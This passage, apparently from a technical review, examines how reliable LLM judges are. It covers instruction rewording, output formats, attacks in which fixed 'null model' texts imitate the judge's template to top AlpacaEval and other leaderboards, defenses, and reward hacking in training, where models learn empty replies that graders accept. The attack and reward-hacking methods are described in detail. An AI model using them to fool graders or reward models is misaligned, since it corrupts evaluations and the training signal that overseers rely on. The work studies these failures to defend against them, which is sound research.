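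Whether a preference for layout is an error depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. Readability may belong in the rubric for a help page, but it probably doesn't belong in one for a test of medical knowledge. The evaluator has to decide this before seeing the verdicts, since otherwise they could call any layout preference good taste or bias, whichever suited them.

The prompt also needs to state the criteria for the verdict. Soumik's basic prompt listed none, so a judge that preferred markdown broke no stated rule. Tripathi and colleagues explicitly told their judges to consider only the formatting rules, so the judges' preference for a confident tone was plainly a mistake.

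A rubric with several criteria can separate legitimate effects of presentation from errors. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) varied the presentation of research ideas and found that judges' scores for clarity changed most, followed by feasibility. Clarity should depend partly on presentation, but describing an experiment more elegantly doesn't make it easier to run, so feasibility scores shouldn't have changed.

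Even when style is a valid criterion, an evaluator can check whether a judge gives it too much weight. A rubric might let layout decide between two equally accurate answers but never outweigh a factual error. Testing whether a judge follows that rule requires pairs in which the neater answer is worse by a known amount, as the assertive answers were when they broke one, two or three rules.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

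Changing the instructions avoids part of the problem, because the answers being judged stay the same. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items with two versions of each instruction. The judges checked facts, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two passages, and picked the better of two answers. For fact-checking, one version was "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other was "Is the following statement accurate?"

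The researchers also repeated each prompt unchanged to separate the effect of wording from ordinary noise. On the coherence task, Llama-3-8B's verdicts matched 100% of the time on repeats and 67% after rewording, so the new wording accounts for the whole drop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts matched 67% of the time on repeats and 62% after rewording, a drop of only 5 percentage points.

The subtraction has a simple mathematical basis. Let pₖ be the probability that the judge gives verdict k under the first wording, and qₖ the probability under the second. Two runs with the first wording agree with probability Σpₖ², two runs with the second agree with probability Σqₖ², and one run of each agrees with probability Σpₖqₖ. The average agreement on repeats minus the agreement across wordings is

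½Σpₖ² + ½Σqₖ² − Σpₖqₖ = ½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)².

This loss is zero if both wordings produce the same probabilities, however noisy the judge is. It can't be negative, and almost any rewording shifts the probabilities a little, so some loss is unsurprising and its size matters more than its presence. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat anything below 2 percentage points as too small to matter.

Noise can also hide the effect of wording. Suppose a rewording lowers a judge's probability of choosing A over B from 55% to 45%. At temperature 0, the verdict changes from A to B every time, a loss of 100 points, but if the judge samples its verdicts, the formula gives a loss of only 1 point. The researchers therefore don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time on repeats.

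For the remaining judges, the average loss was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for facts, 4.5 for choosing the better answer and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Only the losses for coherence and facts clearly exceeded 2 points after the researchers allowed for the similarity of models from the same company. Much of the coherence loss came from the five-point scale used to score it, which gives a judge more chances to move to a neighboring score. Reducing the scores to "high" and "low" cut the coherence loss to 7.4 points.

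The 4.5-point figure is probably too low for nearly equal answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues used only pairs with a clear human majority and offered no tie option. Rewording changed a larger share of verdicts on Yagubyan's close pairs.

Even in these experiments, the two versions must mean the same thing. The benchmark uses only forty pairs of instructions, which readers can inspect, but no independent person or model rated them for equivalence. An earlier version shows how easily such a test can fail. One instruction reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge look unstable. The correct answer also always came first, so a judge that always said "A" looked perfect. The researchers withdrew that version and rebuilt the data.

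When the team ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software instead of calling it directly, its agreement on repeated coherence ratings fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The extra noise masked part of the loss from rewording, so the measured loss shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points.

Other studies lack this baseline. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge kept the same verdict in 92% of 299 conversations when a new prompt changed the output format and told it to reason first. The paper attributes the 24 changed verdicts to noise on ambiguous conversations, but without repeats with the original prompt, there is no way to tell noise from an effect of the new one.

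Telling judges to avoid position bias can make the bias worse. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a report from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, Padolsey found that this instruction increased judges' preference for the second answer by more than 5 percentage points under one labeling scheme. The instruction had different effects with other labels.

Converting the rubric into a fixed scoring specification before judging begins can reduce this sensitivity. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested a method that does this and also adjusts the scores afterward. When the rubric's order and wording changed but its criteria did not, the method's scores stayed fairly stable, while scores from methods that relied more directly on the rubric's text shifted more.

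### Why the output format changes the verdict

The format of the reply can affect a score as much as the wording of the question. Padolsey reports that the same text received an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E. The letter scale listed the most sexist rating first, so the order of the options may explain part of the gap.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked inside five open-weight models for the cause of this inconsistency. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

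A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes numerical signals, called activations, to the next. The researchers compared texts that deserved different ratings and traced which components carried the difference to the output. They used two prompts, one asking for a rating and the other for a label such as yes or no. Some components in the middle and later layers carried the difference under both prompts, and the researchers call these the "latent evaluator". Others, mostly near the end, carried it under only one prompt, and the researchers call these "task formatters".

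They propose that the model first forms a judgment and then converts it into the requested kind of reply, and that most of the inconsistency arises in the second step. Switching off the shared components destroyed the models' ability to rate texts. In four of the five models, it usually harmed answers to factual questions less than switching off a random set of the same size, which suggests that the shared components specialize in judging.

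The most direct test transferred a judgment from the star-rating format to the yes/no format. The researchers recorded the shared components' activations while a model gave a text five stars, then inserted them when the same model was about to answer "No" for a different text. If the components carry the judgment, the answer should change to "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, it changed in at least 99% of cases on three tasks, including one based on preferences between chatbot answers.

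Among the other models, Gemma-3-27B changed its answer 97% of the time on sentence similarity but at most about 5% of the time on the other four tasks. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer at most 25% of the time on any task. Feldhus and colleagues think the final stage in these models often does not use a signal from another format. They acknowledge that the shared components may instead encode the judgment differently in each format, which would undermine the explanation for those cases.

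*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) supports the two-step account with another method. The study negated the question or reversed the meaning of the response labels in the instructions. It then measured how well the models' stated verdicts and a judgment extracted from their internal activations separated positive from negative cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The stated verdicts' score fell by 0.127 on average, while the extracted judgment's score fell by only 0.024.

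Neither experiment tested ties. If the account also holds for pairwise comparison, a judge could represent two answers as equally good and still name a winner, because the final stage favors one of the labels. A change to the reply format might then remove some false preferences without making the judge better at telling answers apart.

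## Attack experiments: fixed answers that top automatic rankings

A null model, whose canned reply never changes, should lose every comparison with a capable reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) built one that matched or beat the best verified models on three popular benchmarks. (The Zheng who led the 2023 MT-Bench study is a different person.)

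The judge for all three benchmarks was GPT-4-1106-Preview, a model from late 2023, at temperature 0. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, and the judge compares each answer with one from that same GPT-4 model and cannot declare a tie. Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 questions, uses an older GPT-4 as the reference and allows ties. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10. The researchers designed their texts around the judge's prompt template and could send the judge as many queries as they liked, but they did not use the benchmarks' questions.

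### Plain fixed texts almost never win

The team first had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive texts as more elaborate versions of the fixed reply "Pick me!". On AlpacaEval, the judge gave them win rates below 1%. One text was an instruction for the judge to ignore its directions and name that text's slot as the winner, and it scored 0.0%. Another was a checklist in which the text was marked as accurate, relevant and complete, and it scored 0.6%.

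More technical attempts did no better. The researchers adapted three earlier methods of attacking AI judges to the null-model setting, and these scored between 0.0% and 0.6%. Using only a string of characters tuned by automated search was also ineffective.

GPT-4 could tell an answer from a canned text, even when the canned text included a request to be chosen, though the paper's title could suggest otherwise. The test was easy because the competing answer was a full one from a strong model. The result therefore shows only that the judge noticed a very large difference in quality, not how it would handle two equally good answers.

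### A text that imitates the judge's form

The judge receives the prompt template and the answers pasted into it as one continuous text, and only headings and punctuation mark where an answer ends and the instructions resume. The texts that did win exploited this with marks that appear to close the answer, followed by a fake copy of the rest of the template. The fake copy has its own question, which asks for no output, and two empty answers.

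According to Zheng, Pang and colleagues, the fixed answer wins on AlpacaEval for a different reason in each order. When the null model is in the second slot, the judge reads the counterfeit pair just before the request for a verdict. Both answers in that pair look empty, so the result depends on position bias. GPT-4 tends to pick the first answer, and the counterfeit form lists the null model's label first. When the null model is in the first slot, the real reference answer comes after the counterfeit question. The reference answer then looks like a long reply to a question that called for no reply, and the judge prefers the null model for following that instruction. Judging the pair in both orders therefore doesn't stop the attack.

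Position bias helps the attack, but the attack can work without it. On MT-Bench, the judge sees only one answer, so position bias can't affect the score, and the null model still got a nearly perfect one. On Arena-Hard-Auto, where the judge could have called two empty answers a tie, the attack text supplied a new list of verdicts without a tie option.

This explanation is the researchers' interpretation of the judge's behavior, but experiments with simpler versions support it. Two less complete imitations of the AlpacaEval form had raw win rates of 5.8% and 18.3%, compared with 59.5% for the full imitation.

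The team then improved the text by adding a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) to the start and tuning that string by random search. At each step, a program replaced one token at random and kept the change unless it made the judge less likely to choose the null model across a few questions from a public dataset. For AlpacaEval, the search used 10 questions and 384 steps.

| Entry | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
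|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit form | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Counterfeit form with tuned tokens | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified model, October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

The lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is well within the margin of error, but the other two are large.

The researchers submitted their entry to AlpacaEval's public leaderboard. In the discussion, titled *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (xszheng2020, 2024), a maintainer wrote that he wouldn't normally accept such a submission but saw value in telling people about the problem. He added the entry after the team put "(adversarial)" in its name.

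### How a correction for length rewarded an empty answer

The null model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was almost ten points higher than its raw win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced the length-controlled score in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* to correct for the judge's preference for long answers. The reference model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be detailed.

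Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on a model. In simplified notation,

p(win) = logistic(a + b × tanh(d / s) + c × g),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Here a is the model's general strength, d is how much longer its answer is than the reference answer, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and g is the difficulty of the question. The regression estimates b and c, which measure how much length and difficulty matter for this model. The tanh function keeps very large differences in length from having an ever larger effect.

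The length-controlled win rate is the average win probability over all questions, computed without the middle term. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. With this correction, the range from concise to detailed narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

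If a model writes short answers and the judge penalizes them, the middle term is negative and dropping it raises the score. This adjustment is often fair. Claude 3 Opus wrote answers about two thirds as long as the reference model's, and the adjustment raised its win rate from 29.0% to 40.4%. But it makes no sense for a null model, because a longer version of its fixed text still wouldn't answer the question.

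The length correction raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. In log-odds, the scale on which the regression adds its terms, this is a rise from 1.20 to 1.86, so the null model gained about 0.65 for being short, ignoring differences between questions. The correction also moved it past the best unverified entry on the leaderboard, which had a raw win rate of 77.6% and a corrected rate of 78.5%. The attack didn't depend on the correction, however, because the null model's raw win rate was already far above the best verified model's.

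The deeper problem is a lack of suitable data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this kind of estimate requires both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. The paper discusses a model that wrote unusually long answers, but a null model is a more extreme case because its answer is always the same length. The difference in length between its answer and the reference answer varies only with the reference answer, so the regression can't separate the effect of length from whatever else distinguishes questions with long reference answers.

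Dubois and colleagues had foreseen a related trick. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the reference and about as long. The short answers lost and the full ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that discourages the regression from attributing a model's poor results to length, which lowered the win rate to 12.2%. The remaining gain of 8.5 points is close to the 9.6 points that the tuned null model gained a few months later.

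Other corrections also have weaknesses. When the win rates for longer and shorter answers were calculated separately and then averaged, the same trick gained 40.8 points. Dividing the win rate by a function of length limited the gain to 3.6 points, but the resulting scores matched Chatbot Arena slightly less well.

### Why a null test and an attack test are different

With the same prompt template and questions, the GPT-4 judge almost never chose a plain canned text but usually chose a specially built one. A null test uses a simple fixed answer to check whether the judge rewards a text that ignores the question. An attack test checks whether someone trying to win can find a text that the judge rewards. Evaluators need to run both because a judge can pass the null test and fail the attack test.

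The two tests also sample texts differently. If one canned text in 10,000 would fool a judge, a tester who tries 16 at random has a 99.8% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who can see the judge's probabilities doesn't have to choose at random, because they can use each small improvement to decide which text to try next.

Results for open-weight judges show how much this matters. Zheng, Pang and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval experiment with four of them, allowing up to 8,192 search steps for the Llama judges:

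| Judge | Counterfeit form | With tuned tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.1% | 95.3% |

These are length-controlled win rates. Testing only the handwritten form would have made all four judges look safe. The researchers suggest that weaker models resisted it because they are worse at following instructions, including fake ones. This apparent resistance disappeared once the attacker tuned the text to those models.

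A null test result can be reported as just an error rate on stated inputs. A report of an attack also needs to include the attacker's budget, what the attacker could see, and the success rate on questions not used in the search. If the tester made only a few attempts, their failure is weak evidence that the judge resists attack.

Null tests can still reveal weaknesses that an attacker might use. For example, showing a judge two blank answers in both orders would reveal whether it habitually picks whichever comes first. But fixing that habit would not stop the judge from misreading the form.

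### Filters, reminders and private templates

An evaluator could catch this null model by checking whether a system gives the same reply to every question. The check takes little effort but is easy to avoid. Zheng, Pang and colleagues also appended their attack text to ordinary GPT-3.5 answers, which differ from question to question, and reached win rates above 90% with Llama-3 judges.

They tested several more general defenses:

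- A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. With the threshold set high enough to accept all of the reference model's answers, the filter also accepted the untuned attack text, whose win rate stayed at 76.8%.
- A reminder to prioritize the first instruction lowered the length-controlled win rate to 62.5%, still above the best verified model.
- Keeping the exact template private did little. The team tuned a text on four paraphrased templates and then tried it on the official one, with Llama-3-8B as the judge. It won 92.1% of the time.
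- Randomly inserting or swapping 20% of the characters reduced the attack's win rate to almost zero. But swapping only 1.25% in GPT-4o's ordinary answers also cut their win rate to almost zero.

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of 15 attacks and 8 defenses on 13 models. They tested whether each attack could raise the scores of deliberately poor answers or make them beat a good reference answer. One attack replaced the answer with an empty one. The strongest combined several kinds of injected instruction. No defense was best on every measure. Breaking the text into different tokens blocked the most attacks but made the judge considerably worse at ordinary work. Asking a language model to screen each answer first was a better compromise, though it required one extra call per answer.

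The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that changing only the judge's prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points in this research. It also describes an attack on PAI-Judge, Alibaba's commercial judging service. Ordinary attacks failed, but an optimized text followed by a long irrelevant passage raised average scores from about 1.5 to more than 6.

### Fixed texts against newer judges

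The closest thing to a retest on recent models is *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026), a study from the research organization FAR.AI. The researchers searched for new fixed texts that would fool seven judges. In each search, a language model proposed a text, was given its results on 20 questions, and revised it, for seven rounds in all. The researchers ran 18 searches for each judge, task and prompt, then tested the best text from each search on 60 new questions.

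The table shows the average success rate with an ordinary prompt. An attack succeeded if the useless answer was marked correct in math grading, scored at least 5 out of 10 on MT-Bench, or beat a real answer from OpenAI's o3-mini on Arena-Hard v2.

| Judge | Math grading | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 21% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 81% | 2% |
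| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | excluded | 2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 48% | 56% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50% | 67% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 51% | 10% |

Fixed texts rarely won a direct comparison but often fooled judges that saw one answer at a time. Seeing a real answer alongside a useless one may make the useless one easier to recognize. The math result is the most worrying, because the judge was given the correct answer and only had to check for a match. The successful texts typically repeated the desired verdict and claimed that someone had already verified the answer. A grader that such texts can fool would be a poor source of reward in training.

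The averages also understate the risk because a real attacker would use the best text found. Some searches found nothing, but others found a text that worked almost every time.

The MT-Bench problem is partly due to the parser, which takes the first score it finds in the judge's reply. If the judge quotes a 10 from the attack text and then gives a 1, the parser records 10. Using the last score instead greatly reduced the typical attack success rate. Gros and Gleave excluded Haiku from this task because it often wrote its score in a format the parser couldn't read.

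The study mainly tested whether presenting the answer as the result of a software tool would stop the judge from obeying it, since developers train models to trust tool results less than instructions from users. The attacks succeeded more often with this format in 29 of 60 comparisons, and there was evidence that the format helped in only one. An explicit warning worked better in some cases. When GPT-5.4 graded math with its instructions in the system message, telling it to distrust the answer reduced the success rate from 43% to 2%. When the same kind of warning was combined with the tool format, the rate was 63%.

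The low rates on Arena-Hard v2 don't show that newer judges would withstand the 2024 method, because seven rounds of proposals from a language model are a much smaller search than hundreds of token changes guided by the judge's own probabilities. No published study appears to have run the original attack text against 2026 judges. Even if that text failed, a version tuned to the new judge might still work. When Zheng, Pang and colleagues moved their best AlpacaEval text from GPT-4 to the older GPT-3.5 without retuning it, its win rate fell from 86.5% to 0.4%.

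## Judges as a source of reward in training

Training can expose a judge's weaknesses without any attacker. When evaluators use a judge to rank models, the answers are already fixed, so the judge's errors can misrank a model but can't change what it writes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers after every update, and each update makes the rewarded ones more likely. Answers that the judge wrongly rewards therefore tend to become more common during training.

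The simplest reward comes from questions with a known answer. The judge receives the question, the model's reply and a reference answer, and decides whether the reply matches the reference. The reward is 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model solves 40% of its questions, and the judge grades real attempts correctly but also accepts one empty phrase on 60% of questions. The model then gets an average reward of 0.4 by attempting the questions and 0.6 by writing the phrase every time.

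This fault harms a ranking only if someone enters a model that writes the phrase, but in training the phrase only has to come up by chance. If one reply in a thousand consists of it, a training step with 1,024 replies will contain about one such reply, and the update will make the phrase more likely. A model that solves 90% of its questions would earn less reward if it always used the phrase, but it could still learn to use it on the questions it can't solve.

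### A run that ended in empty replies

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B graded a model's replies against reference answers. The model being trained stopped solving problems, and its replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They contained only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge consistently marked correct. At the same time, the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, rose sharply.

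The researchers then designed a null test based on this accident. They took ten replies with no content: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, three English openings, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They gave each reply to every question in five benchmarks and counted how often a judge accepted it. The grading is pointwise, meaning the judge compares a single reply with a reference answer, so the error is a false acceptance rather than a false preference between two answers. The table shows the average acceptance rate over the ten replies.

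| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K (school math) | MATH (high-school math) | AIME (competition math) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
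| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |

Testing o1 and Claude 4 only on the multi-subject questions would have missed their failures as judges of math. Both accepted fewer than 1% of the empty replies to the multi-subject questions, but o1 accepted 17.6% of those to school math problems, and Claude 4 accepted more than a quarter on the two harder math sets. Claude 4 marked a single blank space correct on 57.7% of the MATH questions.

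The averages also understate the risk, because a model in training can earn reward by repeating only the most successful reply. On GSM8K, o1 accepted the "step by step" opening 37.3% of the time, about twice its average.

Plain canned texts almost never won the benchmark comparisons in the previous section, where the judge saw a full answer next to them. Here, the judge sees only the empty reply and the reference answer. Standard accuracy tests don't reveal the problem either. Qwen2.5-72B was right on 94.3% of VerifyBench, a public test of judges that grade against reference answers. It also agreed closely with human graders on a separate sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

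When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the reply and the reference answer, the errors mostly disappeared on math. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. The errors may occur because a judge given the question solves it, matches its own solution to the reference, and accepts the reply without checking it. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. On NaturalReasoning, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and the researchers caution that judges often need the question to grade general reasoning.

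### Reasoning, voting and retraining

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five runs did not work consistently as a defense. On the multi-subject questions, this reduced Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3%, but on GSM8K the rate rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose on all five benchmarks, including from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K. The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't show whether reasoning or voting caused the increases.

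Larger judges weren't reliably better. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) accepted the fewest empty replies, but it barely agreed with GPT-4o on ordinary ones. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted few empty replies and agreed well with GPT-4o, but those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty replies.

Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 existing graded replies. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only the first sentence, which usually just restated the task. They labeled these fragments "no", checked that none of the ten test replies was among them, and fine-tuned two Qwen models on all 180,000 examples. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the empty replies across the five benchmarks, and its agreement with human graders matched GPT-4o's.

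Most of that improvement came from the original examples, though. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the empty replies, while an earlier judge, built from the same model and trained on the 160,000 examples alone, accepted 1.1%. Adding the fragments had more effect on the worst case, lowering the highest acceptance rate for any single reply on any benchmark from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Ten fixed replies are also a narrower test than a training run. When the researchers searched for phrases similar to the ones they had, they found "mental process", which fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of the GSM8K questions. A model in training tries far more texts than the researchers did. The low acceptance rates show that the repaired judge rejects these ten replies and probably others like them, but a model in training could still find a different text that fools it.

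### How tiny gaps become full-sized rewards

Empty replies exploit a judge that gives credit where none is due. A judge can also mislead training when every answer deserves the same credit, because of how a common training method processes the scores. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight or sixteen, and the judge scores each of them. A program then converts each score into an advantage:

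advantage = (score − average score in the group) / (standard deviation of the scores in the group).

Training makes tokens more likely if they are in answers with a positive advantage and less likely if they are in answers with a negative advantage. A rule called clipping limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

Suppose the judge scores four equally good answers 0.501, 0.499, 0.500 and 0.500. The average is 0.500 and the standard deviation is √((0.001² + 0.001²)/4), or about 0.0007. Dividing 0.001 by 0.0007 gives an advantage of about 1.41. Now suppose that it scores four very different answers 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5:

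| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal scores | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Advantages | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Very different scores | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantages | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |

The advantages are the same because the division removes the size of the gaps. If all four scores were exactly 0.500, every advantage would be zero and the judge's scores would have no effect on the model. But in GRPO, a difference of a thousandth of a point counts as much as the difference between a perfect answer and a worthless one.

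Coarse scores produce more exact ties, but a single stray score then has a large effect. If a judge gives seven of eight equally good answers a 3 out of 5 and the eighth a 4, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, and the others get −0.38 each.

Limiting the size of a reward doesn't prevent this. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, rewarded answers that agreed with the majority and added an adjustment of at most 0.05 points, based on the model's own token probabilities. The adjustment is small compared with the 2 points between agreeing and disagreeing answers, but when all the answers in a group agree, it is the only difference between their rewards, and the division scales it up to full size. Without the adjustment, the group would have had no effect on training. The adjustment didn't come from an AI judge, but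 arbitrary differences in a judge's scores for equally correct answers would have the same effect.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, express the problem as a formula. Let each score r be the answer's true quality f plus random noise ε with variance τ²:

r = f + ε

variance of the scores ≈ Var(f) + τ².

GRPO divides by the square root of that sum. When the answers are equally good, Var(f) is zero, so the advantages are only noise, scaled up to the usual size however small τ is.

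In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the spread of repeated scores implies a noise variance τ² of about 0.36, while the small gaps between competing answers imply a Var(f) of only about 0.01 for one judge and 0.03 for the other. If each answer received a single score, noise would then account for more than 90% of the variance. A group of answers from one model to one prompt may be as close as the pairs in that study.

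Li and colleagues tested the formula by training Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 prompts with and without the division. The reward came from a separate model that outputs a continuous score. Removing the division raised the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. Removing it made little difference in math training, where a program checked the answers and gave exact rewards of 0 or 1. Both results fit the formula, since exact rewards have no noise for the division to magnify.

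The gains could partly reflect GPT-4o's preferences, because it judged both benchmarks. When the researchers combined quality with their measure of diversity, removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.5 points but lowered the creative writing win rate by 0.9 points.

### Dark images and oversaturated colors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the inflated value an "illusory advantage". They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with reward models that score each image separately, and the scores within a group were often nearly identical. With the reward model HPSv2, the reward kept rising during training, but image quality began to collapse at around step 160 as the colors became heavily oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

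The paper shows that the size of an update contains the factor 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The fault is that this factor keeps updates large when they should shrink. Updates grow if one gap between scores stays the same while σ shrinks, but when all the gaps shrink together, as in the example with four answers, the advantages stay the same.

However, magnified noise can't fully explain the results. Random errors would raise the scores of darker and lighter images equally often, so their effects would mostly cancel over many updates. A steady drift toward dark images requires a reward model that consistently scores them higher, even if only slightly. When the images are otherwise alike, the division makes that small difference count as much as a large one.

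### Smaller updates, skipped groups and ties

Developers can reduce the effect of equal answers by omitting the division, skipping groups that carry no information, or letting the judge declare ties.

Omitting the division makes uninformative groups count for less. Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true quality of the answers in one group has a standard deviation of 0.20, noise makes up 6% of the variance in their scores. If the standard deviation of true quality in another group is 0.01, noise makes up 96%. With the division, both groups have advantages of the same typical size. Without it, the second group's advantages are about a quarter the size of the first's. They are still almost entirely noise, so omitting the division reduces the damage but doesn't improve the judge's verdicts.

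Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) give a reason to skip such groups in *RAGEN-2*. They trained models to act as agents in games and other multi-step tasks. In their derivation, which leaves out the division, the size of the update from the task reward is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the rewards barely differ, little of the update comes from the task. But training also includes terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its outputs varied. These terms don't shrink, so they dominate the update, and the model's reasoning drifts toward generic text that would fit any input.

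To test this, the researchers sorted the prompts for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by how much the rewards varied, and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the prompts. The success rates were 21.1% and 19.5% for the two quarters with the most variation, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the two with the least. The paper says that performance fell steadily from one quarter to the next, but the only large drop was between the upper and lower halves.

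One remedy is to rank the prompts at each training step by the variance of their rewards and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for, say, 90% of the total variance. With an older training method called PPO, this raised the average success rate on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. But with GRPO, another training method, it lowered the success rate by 3 to 5 points on FrozenLake, a navigation game on slippery ice. In the runs with the 5-point drop, all the prompts had similar variance, so the filter discarded useful data. The filter also stopped helping when the researchers made 80% to 100% of the game's moves random, because the rewards then varied mostly by luck.

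That last case is the most relevant to AI judges. In Sokoban, rewards differ because the results of the game differ. But a judge that picks winners among equal answers creates variance in groups that contain no information, and a filter based on variance would keep those groups. It could even rank them above groups where the judge correctly gives equal scores. A developer could correct for random noise by having the judge score each answer twice. The difference between an answer's two scores gives an estimate of τ², and subtracting this from the variance between answers leaves an estimate of Var(f). This doubles the number of calls to the judge and doesn't correct for a stable surface preference.

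Letting the judge declare ties deals with the problem earlier, provided the judge uses the option. *Pref-GRPO* shows what can happen without it. Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with win rates. A pairwise reward model compared the images in each group, and each image's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. The number of calls they report corresponds to one comparison for each of the 28 pairs in a group of eight. If all eight images are identical, each should win 3.5 of its 7 comparisons. That is impossible without ties, so the most even split has four images winning four times and four winning three times. The method still divides by the standard deviation, which gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. If the reward model called every pair a tie and each tie counted as half a win, all eight would have a win rate of 50% and an advantage of zero.

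Even so, training with win rates produced better images. On the team's own benchmark, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model scored 63.6 when trained with UnifiedReward's scores and 69.5 when trained with pairwise comparisons. To separate the causes, the researchers also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates without changing the reward model. This greatly reduced the drift toward dark images but raised the benchmark score only to 64.3. Most of the measured gain therefore came from using a different reward model, while the conversion mainly improved stability. The conversion may have helped because win rates ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so a single extreme score can't dominate a group.

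Rounding the scores would also create ties. Rounded to one decimal place, the four scores of 0.501, 0.499, 0.500 and 0.500 all become 0.5, so their advantages are zero. But 0.549 and 0.551 round to 0.5 and 0.6, and the division turns that gap into a full-sized advantage. Rounding therefore works better when the developer also omits the division. Rounding also discards real differences, as the earlier results on best-of-n selection showed, although in training an unnecessary tie only means a missed chance to learn.

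### Coin flips as a null control

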